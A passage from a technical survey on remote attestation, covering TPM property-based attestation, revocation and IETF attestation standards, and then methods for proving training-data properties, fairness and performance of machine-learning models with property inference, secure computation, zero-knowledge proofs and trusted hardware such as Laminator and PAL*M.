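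No TPM received the new command, but Linux tools now protect disk encryption keys in similar ways. They pack the kernel and its start-up files into one signed file, a unified kernel image, whose effect on the registers is predictable. cyphar (2025), a commenter on the Linux news site LWN, describes how an updater can use the prediction to seal the disk key to the new values, much as the update manager does. In *Linux x86 bootloader and TPM2 policy disk encryption explanation*, sourlemonjuice (2025) instead signs the prediction with a tool called ukify. A chip that follows TPM 2.0, the current version of the specification, can tie the disk key to a signer's public key and release the disk key for any register values the signer has approved, so an update needs a new signature but no re-sealing.

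This is close to property-based sealing, except that the signature shows only that the signer approved the image, not why. sourlemonjuice's set-up also stores the private signing key on the same machine, so an attacker who gains full control of the system can approve a malicious kernel.

### How many reference values change

The bank must update its list of reference values whenever anything the laptop loads after the kernel changes. *SLEUTH* (2018), which describes a system for reconstructing attacks from audit logs, gives some idea of how many updates this could require. The researchers recorded activity on four Ubuntu servers for three to five days. The servers had four security updates in that time, and an upgrade on one server changed 110 packages. Altogether, several thousand program and script files changed, and the servers downloaded more than 10,000 files. A verifier that checks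 hashes would need a new reference value for each changed file that a server later ran.

If the list of accepted hashes is out of date, sound machines fail attestation. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites experiments by Ruffin and others in which unexpected system updates caused false alarms in Keylime, an open-source system that uses TPMs to monitor servers. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) explains that a verifier can't distinguish a legitimate update from tampering by comparing hashes with a list. It recommends that the measurement report include the files' digital signatures.

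According to *Fedora 42 and Systemd/UKI*, the Linux distribution Fedora now offers an optional add-on that supplies Fedora's signature for every file. Each log entry then contains the file's hash and signature, so a verifier can check thousands of files with a single Fedora certificate. But the signature shows only that a file came from Fedora, and old versions with known security holes are signed too. The log also still lists every hash, so the verifier learns as much about the machine as it would without the signatures.

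Some files have no reference value. *Brave New Trusted Boot World* (2022) reports that most popular Linux distributions generated the initrd, a small file system used early in start-up, separately on each machine. The initrd was unsigned and the TPM's registers didn't cover it, so an attacker could alter it without the change appearing in a quote.

*Thingtegrity*, by Rauter, Höller and colleagues, reduces the number of components each verifier has to check. It considers a home gateway that runs services from several companies and has to prove to small devices, such as temperature sensors, that it can be trusted. The gateway hashes all its software. It also examines which files and network functions each ordinary service can use, and runs the service in a sandbox that blocks everything else. If the lighting service can't touch the temperature service's private files, the temperature sensor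 can ignore the lighting service. The sensor needs approved hashes only for the operating system, the temperature service and whatever could interfere with them.

The manufacturer of a service signs each new version, so an update requires no change on the sensors. In the test system, the extra information increased the measurement list from 429 to 506 bytes (about 18%), and opening a file took about 0.1 milliseconds longer. Both increases are small, but the gateway had only six services and the sensors were simulated on a PC.

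### Withdrawing approval after a flaw

Suppose the certifier discovers a bug in version 5 of the kernel that lets one program read another's memory. The laptop never had the certified property, but its certificate remains valid and the bank doesn't notice the problem. Even after the owner installs version 6, an attacker with access to the laptop can restart it with version 5. If the boot loader records the certifier's key, both versions produce the same register value, so the TPM releases the sealed data to the flawed kernel. Configuration attestation handles this better, because version 5 has its own hash and the bank can delete it from the list.

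This attack is called a version rollback. Thingtegrity also appears to be open to it, since its signatures cover a service's name, hash and the property, but no expiry date. *A practical property-based bootstrap architecture* (Korthaus, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2009) offers a solution that needs no contact with a third party and remains secure even if the TPM's owner is dishonest. A film company would need the second guarantee, because it wants to restrain the owner. The paper also applies the design to secure boot on mobile devices, so that a device refuses to start software that lacks the property and its user can rely on the system that loads.

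Preventing rollback keeps out versions that the machine has recorded as obsolete, but the machine or the bank still has to receive notice that version 5 is flawed. The simplest solution is to use certificates that expire quickly. If they lasted one week, the bank would go on accepting version 5 for up to seven days after the flaw was discovered, or three and a half days on average. The certifier would have to sign everything again each week, which comes to 1,560 certificates a year for 30 component versions, or about three million for all 59,049 whole configurations.

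Computers can sign that many certificates easily. The greater problem is that every laptop now depends on the certifier. If it stops issuing certificates for a week, all the sound machines fail attestation along with the flawed ones, and owners may lose access to data sealed to the property. Somebody also has to check the date on each certificate. An owner can defeat a check by the boot loader by setting the laptop's clock back. The bank could check instead, but it would have to see the date or obtain a proof about it, even though the certificate is supposed to stay hidden. A longer certificate lifetime makes an outage less harmful but leaves flawed software approved for longer.

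With a revocation list, the certifier has to act only when it finds a flaw. The bank can give the laptop the latest list and ask for a cryptographic proof that the laptop's hidden configuration isn't on it. If a boot loader has to enforce the list, an attacker who controls the network can withhold it.

Nexus avoids issuing certificates that may later become false. To be able to withdraw a claim S, a developer signs the statement "if S is still valid, then S". Each time a program needs to rely on S, a separate process reports whether S is still valid. Only that program receives the answer, and it can't pass the answer on as evidence. Withdrawal takes effect at the next request, but the process has to be available for every check. Sirer and colleagues found that consulting an outside process roughly doubled the time a permission check took.

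### A break-in after the measurement

If an attacker exploits a bug in the laptop's browser while it is running, the registers stay the same and a fresh quote still looks valid. One response is to keep measuring the system as it runs. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files as the system loads them, and Keylime regularly collects the resulting log with a new quote. In a test for *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), researchers ran a script that was not on a server's approved list. Keylime detected it in under a second and could then revoke the server's network and disk keys, which would isolate the server. Measuring did not noticeably slow the compilation of a Linux kernel, which opens and runs a great many files.

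This catches an attacker who loads a new program, but not one who only changes memory. *TPM-Attest* (2026) proposes using TPM reports instead of drivers to detect cheating in computer games. Its comparison shows that the drivers inspect the memory of running programs, but neither *TPM-Attest* nor Keylime does. Ruffin and others also found five weaknesses that let attackers evade IMA. *PRA-TLS* notes that automatically generated policies reduce these problems, but the verifier must still monitor the machine continuously. *PDRIMA* (2025) reviews two decades of improvements to IMA and concludes that they all depend on a correct kernel, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can undermine them.

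A property lasts longer if the machine enforces it. In Thingtegrity, a hash taken earlier doesn't reveal that someone has taken over a running service, but the sandbox still keeps the attacker away from other services' files unless the compromised service is privileged. Nexus can place a monitor between a program and everything it communicates with to block whatever the policy forbids. On the test web server, monitoring halved throughput in the worst case, but caching earlier decisions reduced the loss to 6%.

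After someone takes over a program, "this program cannot reach the network" can remain true as long as the kernel is intact, but "this program is an approved browser" gives the bank almost no assurance. The bank should therefore prefer properties that the laptop enforces, particularly if it will rely on the attestation for more than a few minutes.

### What became of the idea

No TPM specification has adopted property attestation. A TPM 2.0 quote reports register values, and the chip has no command to sign a property or a disguised configuration. The closest feature in the specification ties a key to a signer's approval, but this controls access to the key and doesn't show a remote party what the approval means.

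Company networks looked like a possible first use. In *Analysis and evaluation of property-based NAC policies within the context of TNC*, Cebrián Benito (2009) studied how to add property policies to Trusted Network Connect, the TCG's specification for deciding which machines may join a network. A company knows its own computers, but it can't list in advance the configurations of those that guests and employees bring.

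Researchers still use the name, sometimes with a weaker meaning. *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (2022) describes property-based attestation for specialised processors such as AI accelerators. The device extends a register with a preset value for each configuration step, and the user compares the result with the manufacturer's list of accepted values. This differs little from using an ordinary list of reference values. In 2026, Imamura proposed a new form of property attestation for secret software.

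### Passing on a verdict instead of measurements

Mainstream standards did adopt one part of the idea, the intermediary that examines a machine and reports a conclusion. Birkholz and colleagues describe it in RFC 9334, which the IETF published in January 2023. The laptop produces evidence, a verification service checks it against a policy, and the bank receives an *attestation result*, to which it applies its own policy. The laptop can either send its evidence to the service and carry the result to the bank, like a traveller with a passport, or send the evidence to the bank, which forwards it to the service for a background check.

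Another IETF standard, the Entity Attestation Token (RFC 9711), provides a common format for signed claims about a device. A token can contain the raw measurements, or only a statement of whether they matched the reference values. A bank that uses this format and the scale of verdicts in the draft by Voit and colleagues can accept a customer's laptop without maintaining reference values itself.

IBM's 2004 verification proxy worked in much the same way, but it was meant to hide the configuration from the bank. In the IETF's design, whether the configuration stays hidden depends on which route the evidence takes and what the service puts in the result.

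| Arrangement | Who can read the measurements | What reaches the bank |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's proxy | The proxy | A list of properties |
| IETF, laptop carries the result | The service | The result |
| IETF, bank forwards the evidence | The service and the bank | The evidence and the result |
| The same, with evidence encrypted for the service | The service | Unreadable evidence and the result |

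The result may name the software even when the bank can't read the measurements. Voit and colleagues require the result to do so for enclaves and confidential virtual machines.

The two designs also differ in whose judgment the bank accepts. IBM's proxy could use only property certificates from certifiers that the bank had named. An IETF verification service applies its operator's policy, so the bank relies on the operator's competence as well as its honesty. But withdrawing approval is simple, because the service sees the exact configuration. Once the operator learns of the flaw in version 5, the service can reject that version the next time a laptop submits evidence. A laptop that already has a favourable result can keep showing it until it expires. Short lifetimes work better for these results than for property certificates, because the service examines the machine again before issuing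 a new result.

Neither design hides the configuration from the intermediary, which must read the measurements to judge them. IETF's *RATS Privacy Framework* (2026), a first draft from June, warns that a malicious verification service or bank could use attestation to force a device to reveal sensitive data. It notes that the token standard allows encrypted evidence, and that RFC 9334 mentions only in passing that the service should prove its own identity. The draft proposes consistent rules for handling sensitive claims and the conclusions drawn from them. Encryption would keep the customer's software list from the bank and eavesdroppers, but she would still have to trust the service with it.

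## Attesting properties of training data without revealing the data

So far the bank has been the verifier. Suppose it now trains a machine-learning model on the records of past borrowers to predict which new applicants will repay a loan. A regulator, or another lender that wants to buy the model, asks what share of those records describe women. The records are confidential and valuable to the bank's competitors, so the bank wants to prove this one fact without revealing anything else in them, much as its customer wanted to prove that her laptop was sound without listing her software.

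Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, applied property attestation to this situation. A shorter version appeared at a security conference in 2024. They defined *ML property attestation* as a technical way for a prover (such as the company that trained a model) to demonstrate to a verifier (such as a customer or regulator) that the model has some property. They worked out one case in detail, the *distributional property*, a statistic of the training data such as the share of records that describe women.

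Attesting a property of training data is easier than attesting a computer in that nobody needs a certifier to decide whether the property holds. A computer can count the women in a dataset, whereas experts can disagree about whether an operating system isolates its programs. It is harder in that ordinary training leaves no trustworthy record of which data went in, whereas a machine with a TPM measures its software as it loads. The bank therefore has to prove both that a dataset has the right proportion of women and that the model was trained on that dataset, and the second proof accounts for nearly all the overhead.

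### The legal motive

Duddu and colleagues were responding to two pieces of draft legislation, a 2022 bill in the US Congress and the European Union's AI Act, which has since become law. The European Commission's *Article 10* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act's rule on data, requires the datasets behind a high-risk AI system to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and to have "the appropriate statistical properties", including with regard to the people on whom the system will be used.

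The rule does not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that will supervise the rules.

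Article 10 contains no percentages, so somebody has to turn "sufficiently representative" into a target, say 45 to 55% women, before anyone can attest to it. Providers must take account of the place and setting in which the system will operate, so a dataset that suits a Finnish lender might not suit a Spanish one. The bank may also lack the information it needs to measure some properties. It can't count its white borrowers unless it has recorded their race, and the European Union allows companies to process such sensitive data to detect bias only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

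A European regulator may not need an attestation. The 2026 regulation lets the EU's AI Office enter a company's premises and examine its data, at least for the systems the office supervises. A lender that wants to buy the bank's model has no such power, so it has more to gain from a proof.

### Four requirements

Duddu and colleagues set four requirements for a method of attestation:

- *Confidentiality.* Neither the verifier nor anyone else learns anything more about the training data.
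- *Effectiveness.* The method rarely accepts a model whose data lacks the property, and rarely rejects one whose data has it.
- *Robustness.* False acceptances stay rare even if the prover cheats.
- *Efficiency.* Both sides can afford the computing and communication.

Handing over the records fails the first requirement. It also fails the third, because a dishonest bank could hand over a balanced dataset that it never used.

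### Reading the proportion from the model

The cheapest of their three methods relies on what a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, give away about the data. *Property inference* means deducing a distributional property of the training data from access to the trained model. Researchers had studied it as an attack. Here the prover hands over the weights voluntarily, and the verifier carries out the attack with permission:

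1. The verifier takes its own data, from the same population as the prover's, and draws many training sets with known proportions, from no women at all up to nothing but women.
2. It trains a model on each of these sets. These "shadow models" stand in for the models that provers might submit.
3. It trains a classifier that looks at a model's first layer of weights and decides whether the training data had the required proportion.
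4. It runs the classifier on the prover's model and accepts or rejects it.

The classifier uses only the first layer because, in earlier work on property inference, this layer reflected the proportions better than later ones. It also ignores the order of the neurons, which doesn't affect what a model does.

Training a thousand shadow models and ten classifiers on a single GPU took just under an hour for census data and about six hours for X-ray images. The verifier does this once for each property and can then check any number of provers with almost no further computation.

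Duddu and colleagues tested the method on four statistics. The table gives the share of qualifying models the classifier accepted when set to accept 5% of non-qualifying ones.

| Dataset and statistic | At the lowest and highest targets | At the worst target |
|---|---|---|
| Citations between papers, average links per paper | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.24 (about 11 links) |
| X-rays of hands, share of female patients | 0.96 and 0.95 | 0.39 (about 60%) |
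| Census records, share of women | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.12 (about 40% and about 70%) |
| Census records, share of white people | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.05 (about 70%) |

Most of these targets already accept a range of values. The classifier could not reliably recognise exact proportions, so the researchers also counted neighbouring values as correct. For example, "about 70%" covers 60%, 70% and 80%.

For census data that was about half white, the classifier accepted only 10% of the models that qualified and 5% of those that did not. If it tested equal numbers of each, an accepted model would have a two-in-three chance of qualifying. For data about 70% white, it accepted 5% of both groups, so an accepted model was no more likely to qualify than a rejected one.

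The method fails where a regulator would most want to use it. When the target was half women, about the share in most populations, the classifier accepted only 13% of the census models that met it. It worked perfectly on census data with no women or no men, but hardly anyone would require either. Models trained on data with 40% and 60% women differ much less in their first layers than models trained on all-male and all-female data.

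### Changing the weights to fool the classifier

A dishonest bank can also alter the weights that the classifier reads. Duddu and colleagues tried an attack in which the prover trains its own imitation of the verifier's classifier, then finds small changes to the model's first layer that make the imitation accept the model. The prover then holds that layer fixed and retrains the later layers to recover any lost accuracy. The final model usually lost little or no accuracy, although in one X-ray test accuracy fell from 78% to 70%.

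In the citation tests, the attack made the classifier accept every altered model, a false acceptance rate of 1.00. After the researchers retrained the classifier with altered models among its examples, the rate in those tests fell to zero. This defence was much less successful on census data, where the classifier still accepted up to 35% of altered models. For data that was about 80% white, the rate rose from 10% to 19%.

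Duddu and colleagues conclude that the retrained classifier makes the method robust. That is reasonable for the citation data, but a false acceptance rate of 35% is seven times what they allow for honest provers, and they require false acceptances to stay low when the prover cheats. Retraining also made the classifier stricter with some honest provers. For census data in which about 10% of people were white, it accepted 21% of qualifying models before retraining and only 6% afterwards.

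### Computing on data that nobody can see

The second method replaces the guess with an exact calculation by two servers, neither of which can read the data. It uses *secret sharing*, in which the prover splits each number x into two shares that add up to x modulo some fixed Q. The prover picks the first share at random and calculates the second, so either share on its own is a random number.

With Q = 100, let 1 stand for a woman and 0 for a man:

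| Record | Value | Server A's share | Server B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Second | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Third | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Total modulo 100 | 2 | 24 | 78 |

Each server adds up its own column. The two totals, 24 and 78, add up to 102, which is 2 modulo 100, so two of the three records describe women. Neither server has learned anything about any record. In the actual protocol, the servers also keep the total in shares and compare it with the requirement, so the verifier learns only whether the dataset passed.

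This count alone would prove little, because the bank could submit one dataset for counting and train its model on another. The servers therefore also train a model on the same shares they counted. The verifier receives both shares of the result and both shares of the trained model, and adds each pair to recover the result and the model. It can then check that this model gives the same outputs as the one the bank submitted. Duddu and colleagues assume the outputs will match if the bank has disclosed its training settings. If the bank shares a different dataset, the servers train a model on that one, so the result is still true of the model the verifier receives.

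It might seem simpler for the bank and the verifier to play the parts of the two servers themselves. But in the affordable versions of these protocols, which assume that everyone follows the rules, the bank would hold one share of the final yes-or-no answer. By flipping its share, it could turn a no into a yes. Protocols that prevent this exist, but they cost far more. Duddu and colleagues instead use two outside companies, which have to follow the protocol and must not pool their shares, since together they could reconstruct the whole dataset. (They rejected TEEs because of side-channel attacks and because every party would need the hardware.)

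The method makes no false acceptances or rejections as long as those assumptions hold, but training with it requires a lot of communication between the servers. Servers can add shares without communicating, but they must exchange messages for each multiplication, and training a neural network takes an enormous number of multiplications. Counting the records required about 0.01 gigabytes of traffic between the servers. Training took between 18 and 35 minutes per prover and required between 229 and 1,438 gigabytes of traffic. At one gigabit per second, transferring the larger amount would take more than three hours.

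These networks were also small. The one for census data had three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons. The researchers could not run the method on the citation data because their software did not support secure training of the kind of model used for that data.

### A cheap filter and an expensive check

The third method, which Duddu and colleagues call hybrid attestation, runs the classifier on every prover and the secure computation on only some. The verifier can arrange this in two ways, depending on which kind of classifier error it wants to keep rare.

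If the verifier fixes false acceptances at 5%, a rejected prover can appeal to the servers for a final decision. Honest provers will appeal and win, so the classifier's mistakes don't harm them. How much money this saves depends on the target. If a hundred honest provers had census data in which about half the people were white, the classifier would accept ten and the other ninety would appeal. At 18 to 35 minutes each, the appeals would keep the servers busy for 27 to 53 hours, only a tenth less than without the classifier. For targets at the extremes, hardly anyone would need to appeal.

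If the verifier instead fixes false *rejections* at 5%, nobody can appeal, and the verifier spot-checks some of the provers it has accepted. Suppose it has accepted N = 100, of which z = 10 should have failed, and it picks n = 20 at random for the secure computation. The chance that exactly t of the ten are among those picked is

P(t) = C(z, t) · C(N − z, n − t) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The check catches two on average, and two is also the likeliest number, with a probability of about 32%. The chance that it catches none is

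P(0) = C(90, 20) / C(100, 20) ≈ 0.095

or about 10%. After twenty expensive computations, the verifier has probably reduced the number of false acceptances from ten to eight.

On average, spot checks catch the same share of false acceptances as the share of provers checked, so the verifier has to check half of the provers to remove half of the false acceptances. Spot checks are more useful as a deterrent. A cheat here has a one-in-five chance of being caught, so a prover expects to lose by cheating if the penalty is more than four times what it would gain by getting away with it.

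The example also assumes that the classifier is a fairly good filter. When about half the people in the census data were white, a classifier set to wrongly reject 5% of good models rejected only 15% of the models that should have failed. The hybrid method is never less accurate than the classifier and usually takes fewer resources than the secure computation, but it saves little for targets near the middle of the range.

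### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A proof that the bank could produce by itself and anyone could check would be better than either the classifier or the servers. In 2023 Duddu and colleagues ruled out zero-knowledge proofs because none was efficient enough for *backpropagation*, the step of training that works out how to adjust each weight. The only practical proof of training covered logistic regression, a simple method that amounts to a single layer of weights. Garg and colleagues, who developed that proof, had suggested using it to attest properties but had not tried to.

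A *zero-knowledge proof of training* uses commitments, like the protocols for hiding a computer's configuration. The bank commits to its dataset and to the finished weights, and proves that running a stated training procedure on the committed data produces the committed weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system that builds on this. Once the bank has given the proof of training, an auditor can ask for the value of any function of the data or the model, such as the share of women in the data, and the bank replies with the value and a proof that the calculation was correct. The bank has to make the computationally heavy proof of training only once, however many questions follow, and the system uses no outside servers.

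*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the public part of the proof effectively contains the training procedure itself, which companies often treat as a trade secret.

Training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model because it consists of a long series of steps, each depending on the one before. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected proving times for the main systems. Kaizen, from 2024, needed 882 seconds to prove one step for an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, a thousand steps would take about ten days, and training an image classifier commonly requires many more steps. ZkAudit needed 328 seconds per step for a model with 3.5 million weights. Another system, which also proves that the training protected individual records by adding random noise, took 100 hours for a logistic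 regression with 41,000 weights.

Fine-tuning, in which a company adapts an existing model to its own data, is easier to prove. A common technique called LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a few small matrices beside them, which leaves much less to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds per step for a language model, or 31.2 seconds with matrices twice the size. At 16.8 seconds per step, 10,000 steps would take about two days on one machine. A laptop can check the final proof in less than a fifth of a second. *VeriLoRA* (2025) also proves LoRA fine-tuning step by step. Neither proof covers the original model's training data, so the bank could prove the share of women in its own records but not in the data the original developer used.

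A bank might use XGBoost, a decision-tree method popular for tables of data like loan records, instead of a neural network. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies proofs of training to XGBoost.

### Proving fairness instead

The regulator presumably cares about the share of women in the data because it wants the model to treat women fairly. Duddu and colleagues distinguish balanced data from a fair model, but they overstate the link when they call balanced data a prerequisite for fairness. Their reason is that biased data tends to produce more biased models. In *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), a company can instead train its model any way it likes, adjust the model's decisions until they meet a fairness measure on a committed dataset, and prove in zero knowledge that they do. But the company itself commits to that dataset, and the result may not hold for people who aren't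 in it.

One common measure, *statistical parity*, is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. If the bank's model approves 60% of men and 52% of women, the difference is 0.08. The bank can prove this figure by proving the model's decision for each person in a large test set, but the computation quickly becomes impractical. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a method that reduces the number of decisions to prove from a million to 7,600, but estimates that the proof would still take 343,000 seconds, or four days, for a network with 62,000 weights.

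FairZK calculates a limit on a model's unfairness from its weights and summary statistics about the population, such as the difference between men's and women's average incomes, without using individual decisions. For example, a model might score applicants by adding 0.3 times their income to 0.1 times their years in a job, both on a suitable scale. If men average 0.5 higher on income and 0.2 lower on years in a job, their average score is 0.3 · 0.5 − 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.13 higher than women's. For a neural network, Zhang and colleagues also account for how far each layer can widen such a difference and how far individuals differ from their group's average.

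This took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million weights. The result applies to any group of people with the same summary statistics, which is an improvement on a result for a single test set. However, it gives a limit on the difference, not the actual difference, so a fair model could get a poor score. If the statistics come from a national census, the result might not apply to people who apply for loans, because they are not a random sample of the population.

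### Proving how well the model performs

A buyer may be more interested in whether the model works. To prove the model's accuracy, the seller can commit to its weights and prove that the model with those weights produced each answer in a test. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a review, lists a system that proves one answer from VGG-16, an image classifier, in 2.2 seconds, compared with 88 seconds for an earlier system. At that speed, a test with 10,000 images would take about six hours. Proofs for language models take longer. The review gives 150 seconds for each token (a word or part of a word) that the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 produces.

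This takes far less computation if the verifier gives up some certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the prover commit to every intermediate value in the calculation and then reveal only the values along a path through the network. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds, whereas a full proof for Llama-2-7B takes 388 seconds. But the prover must also reveal the weights along that path, which a company that wants to keep its model secret may not accept.

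Liang and colleagues' system proves only how a finished language model performs, although they call it a proof of training. The auditor first chooses a measure, normally the *loss*, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token of a text. The auditor reveals the texts only after the trainer has committed to the weights. This works rather like a nonce, since the trainer can't prepare the model for texts it hasn't seen. The trainer then proves the model's loss on those texts.

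Because the proof leaves out the training steps, the time it takes does not depend on how long the training lasted. For a text of 512 tokens, the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Liang and colleagues added up these times from measurements of separate operations on made-up inputs, so a complete proof for a real model might take longer. One text is also a small test, and proving a thousand texts one at a time would take about 15 hours for the smallest of these models.

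An auditor could use the same system to compare the model's loss on texts about two groups of people, or to look for signs that the model has memorised a particular text. The auditor could not use it to establish the share of women in the training data, because many datasets can produce a model with the same loss.

The table compares the largest models and the times for each kind of proof. The researchers used different hardware, so small differences mean little.

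| What the proof covers | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| One step of full training (Kaizen) | Image classifier, 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds |
| One step of LoRA fine-tuning (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*) | Language model | 17 to 31 seconds |
| A limit on unfairness (Zhang and colleagues) | Neural network, 47 million weights | 343 seconds |
| Loss on one text of 512 tokens (Liang and colleagues) | Language model, 13 billion weights | 131 seconds |

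Only the first two rows connect a model to its data, which is the subject of Article 10. The model in the first row is more than a thousand times smaller than the one in the last. Companies have not started selling even the easier proofs, which cover only a model's outputs. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors and found that none offered zero-knowledge proofs of this kind as a product. It attributes this to the computing they require, which is still orders of magnitude too expensive for the largest models.

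### Invented records

Suppose the bank's data is only 30% women and the target is 50%. The bank could make up enough records of women to reach the target, commit to the enlarged dataset and train on it. The proofs of training and the two servers' count would all still be correct. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which proves other claims about a model relative to its training data, assumes that the committed data is authentic, which rules out this kind of cheating. It suggests that outside authentication, trusted sources or further proofs could guarantee authenticity. For example, a credit bureau might sign each record, and the bank could prove that every record in its dataset carries a valid signature. This would again require a certifier, but to vouch for borrowers' records instead of software.

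## Attesting training, evaluation and outputs with secure hardware

Zero-knowledge proofs of training are slow because the bank has to prove every step of the arithmetic. Secure hardware offers a shortcut. The bank runs the operation once inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the hardware signs a record of what happened:

quote = Sign(code, H(inputs), H(outputs), challenge)

Here *code* is the measurement of the program in the TEE, and the challenge is a nonce or timestamp. Suppose the program calculates the percentage of women in the loan records and returns 48%. The regulator checks the signature, confirms that the hash of 48% matches the signed output hash, and compares the program's measurement with the reference value for a published program that does this calculation. If all three checks pass, the published program got 48% from a dataset with the signed hash, and the regulator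 hasn't seen any of the records.

This is still configuration attestation. It avoids most of the usual objections because the bank has no reason to hide a counting program, and the regulator needs reference values only for that program and the software it runs on. In 2004, Haldar and colleagues' TrustedVM also used a known program to examine an unknown one. However, the regulator has to trust the hardware, which a zero-knowledge proof doesn't require.

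### Laminator

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, built the first system of this kind for machine learning. Companies already publish *model cards*, which briefly describe a model's intended use, training and test scores, and *datasheets*, which describe datasets, but readers have to trust the developer that both are accurate. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face will compute and sign some scores itself, but the developer has to hand over the model, and this doesn't help with data that the developer can't disclose. Laminator attaches a quote to each claim in these documents, and adds an *inference card* that ties a single output to its input and model.

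It runs in Intel SGX enclaves and uses Gramine, a tool that lets ordinary Python programs run inside them. Gramine hashes the program and the libraries it uses, so the enclave's measurement covers them all. One enclave computes statistics of a dataset, a second trains a model, a third tests a model's accuracy, fairness and robustness, and a fourth answers queries. Supporting a new property requires writing a new measuring script.

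The verifier also needs a list of which enclave may attest to which property. Without one, a bank could write an enclave that always reports 50% women, and the hardware would still produce a valid signature for its output. So somebody still has to certify code, but only a script for each property instead of everything a machine might run.

Signing took between 15 and 32 milliseconds for every task, and hashing took longer for larger inputs. Both took far less time than training. Laminator added 1.2 seconds to the 311 minutes it took to train an image classifier with 9.2 million weights. Kaizen, the zero-knowledge system, takes about 15 minutes to prove a single step of training for a network of the same design. In other tests, Laminator added at most 0.35% to the time for measuring accuracy and about 2% to the time for computing statistics.

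The relative overhead was much higher for single answers. The smallest model took 0.75 milliseconds to load and answer, and attesting the answer took another 30 milliseconds. An enclave can avoid this by attesting a signing key once and then signing each answer in software, which reduces the extra time to between 17% and 117% of the time taken without attestation. (The paper's table prints these as 0.17% and 1.17%, but the times beside them show that the numbers are fractions.) Most of the remaining extra time is spent hashing the model again for every answer.

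Laminator does not extend to large models because it does all its computing on an ordinary processor inside an enclave. Its larger text classifier has fewer than two million weights and still took 59 hours to train. A language model has thousands of times as many weights and needs a GPU. Its training data may also be too large for protected memory, in which case the data has to stay on a disk that the bank controls.

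### Properties as relations between inputs and outputs

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), a group that includes three of Laminator's designers, address these problems in *PAL\*M*. They also give a general definition. An attestation concerns an *operation*, its *inputs* and its *outputs*, and a *property* is an expression that describes a relation between the three. The table lists their main cases. (A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens.)

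| Operation | Inputs | Outputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Dataset D | Prepared dataset D′ | D′ = PreProc(D) |
| Statistic | Dataset D | Distribution A | A = Dist(D) |
| Training | Dataset, architecture, settings, tokenizer | Model M | M = Train(inputs) |
| Fine-tuning or compression | Model, tokenizer, settings, type of change, any new data | Model M′ | M′ = Opt(inputs) |
| Evaluation | Model M, tokenizer, test data T | Score | Score = Eval(M, tokenizer, T) |
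| Single answer | Question q, model M, tokenizer | Answer r | r = M(tokenizer(q)) |
| Answer in a chat | Question q, model M, tokenizer | Answer r, history of the chat | r = M(tokenizer(earlier history, q)) |

A property in this sense can hold for a poor model. The relation in the evaluation row holds for a score of 20% as well as one of 90%, so the verifier has to decide which scores are acceptable. Similarly, a training attestation establishes that a certain program made the model from certain data, but the verifier has to know what that program does and why the data is suitable.

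The prototype runs in a confidential virtual machine under Intel TDX, with an NVIDIA H100 GPU that also supports attestation. If the bank is the prover, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The bank's hypervisor starts the virtual machine, and TDX measures its image. The virtual machine and the GPU exchange keys to encrypt the traffic between them.
2. An *initiator*, meaning whoever wants the operation done, names the operation and sends a challenge and the inputs, or specifies where to find them. The bank's machine saves the inputs to its ordinary disk.
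3. The virtual machine reads the inputs into protected memory, hashes them and runs the operation, with the GPU if necessary.
4. It hashes the outputs and passes these hashes to the TDX module along with the input hashes, the operation and the challenge. If it used the GPU, it also includes the GPU's signed report of its firmware and settings.
5. The processor combines all this with the virtual machine's measurement in a report, and adds a code computed with a secret key so that the hypervisor can't alter the report unnoticed.
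6. Intel's quoting enclave, a small SGX program, checks the code and signs the report, which produces the quote.
7. The initiator passes the quote to any number of verifiers, along with the outputs unless they are confidential.

The bank controls the disk in step 2, but if it alters the data, the virtual machine hashes the altered data and the quote contains the wrong hash. A verifier sees only hashes of confidential inputs and outputs, although a hash can still leak some information about the data.

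Verifiers may check an attestation months after the operation, so they can't each send a nonce beforehand. For training, Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend using a timestamp instead. Attesting answers needs more care, because the bank could ask the model the same question repeatedly and show only the quote for the answer it liked. A verifier can make this harder by publishing nonces that expire quickly, or by accepting only attestations of whole chat sessions, which include the earlier answers.

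### Hashing records in any order

If the dataset fits in protected memory, the virtual machine can hash it once while loading it. Larger datasets, such as The Pile, a collection of over 800 gigabytes of training text, stay on disk, and the training software reads records as it needs them. PAL\*M hashes each of these records when it reads it, because if it hashed the whole file at the start, the bank could swap records before training reached them.

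The rule by which a TPM extends its registers would not work here. Training usually reads records in random order, and every order would leave a different final value. PAL\*M uses a *multiset hash* instead. It converts each record to a number and multiplies the numbers together modulo a prime, so the order makes no difference. Take the prime 101 and three records that hash to 5, 7 and 11:

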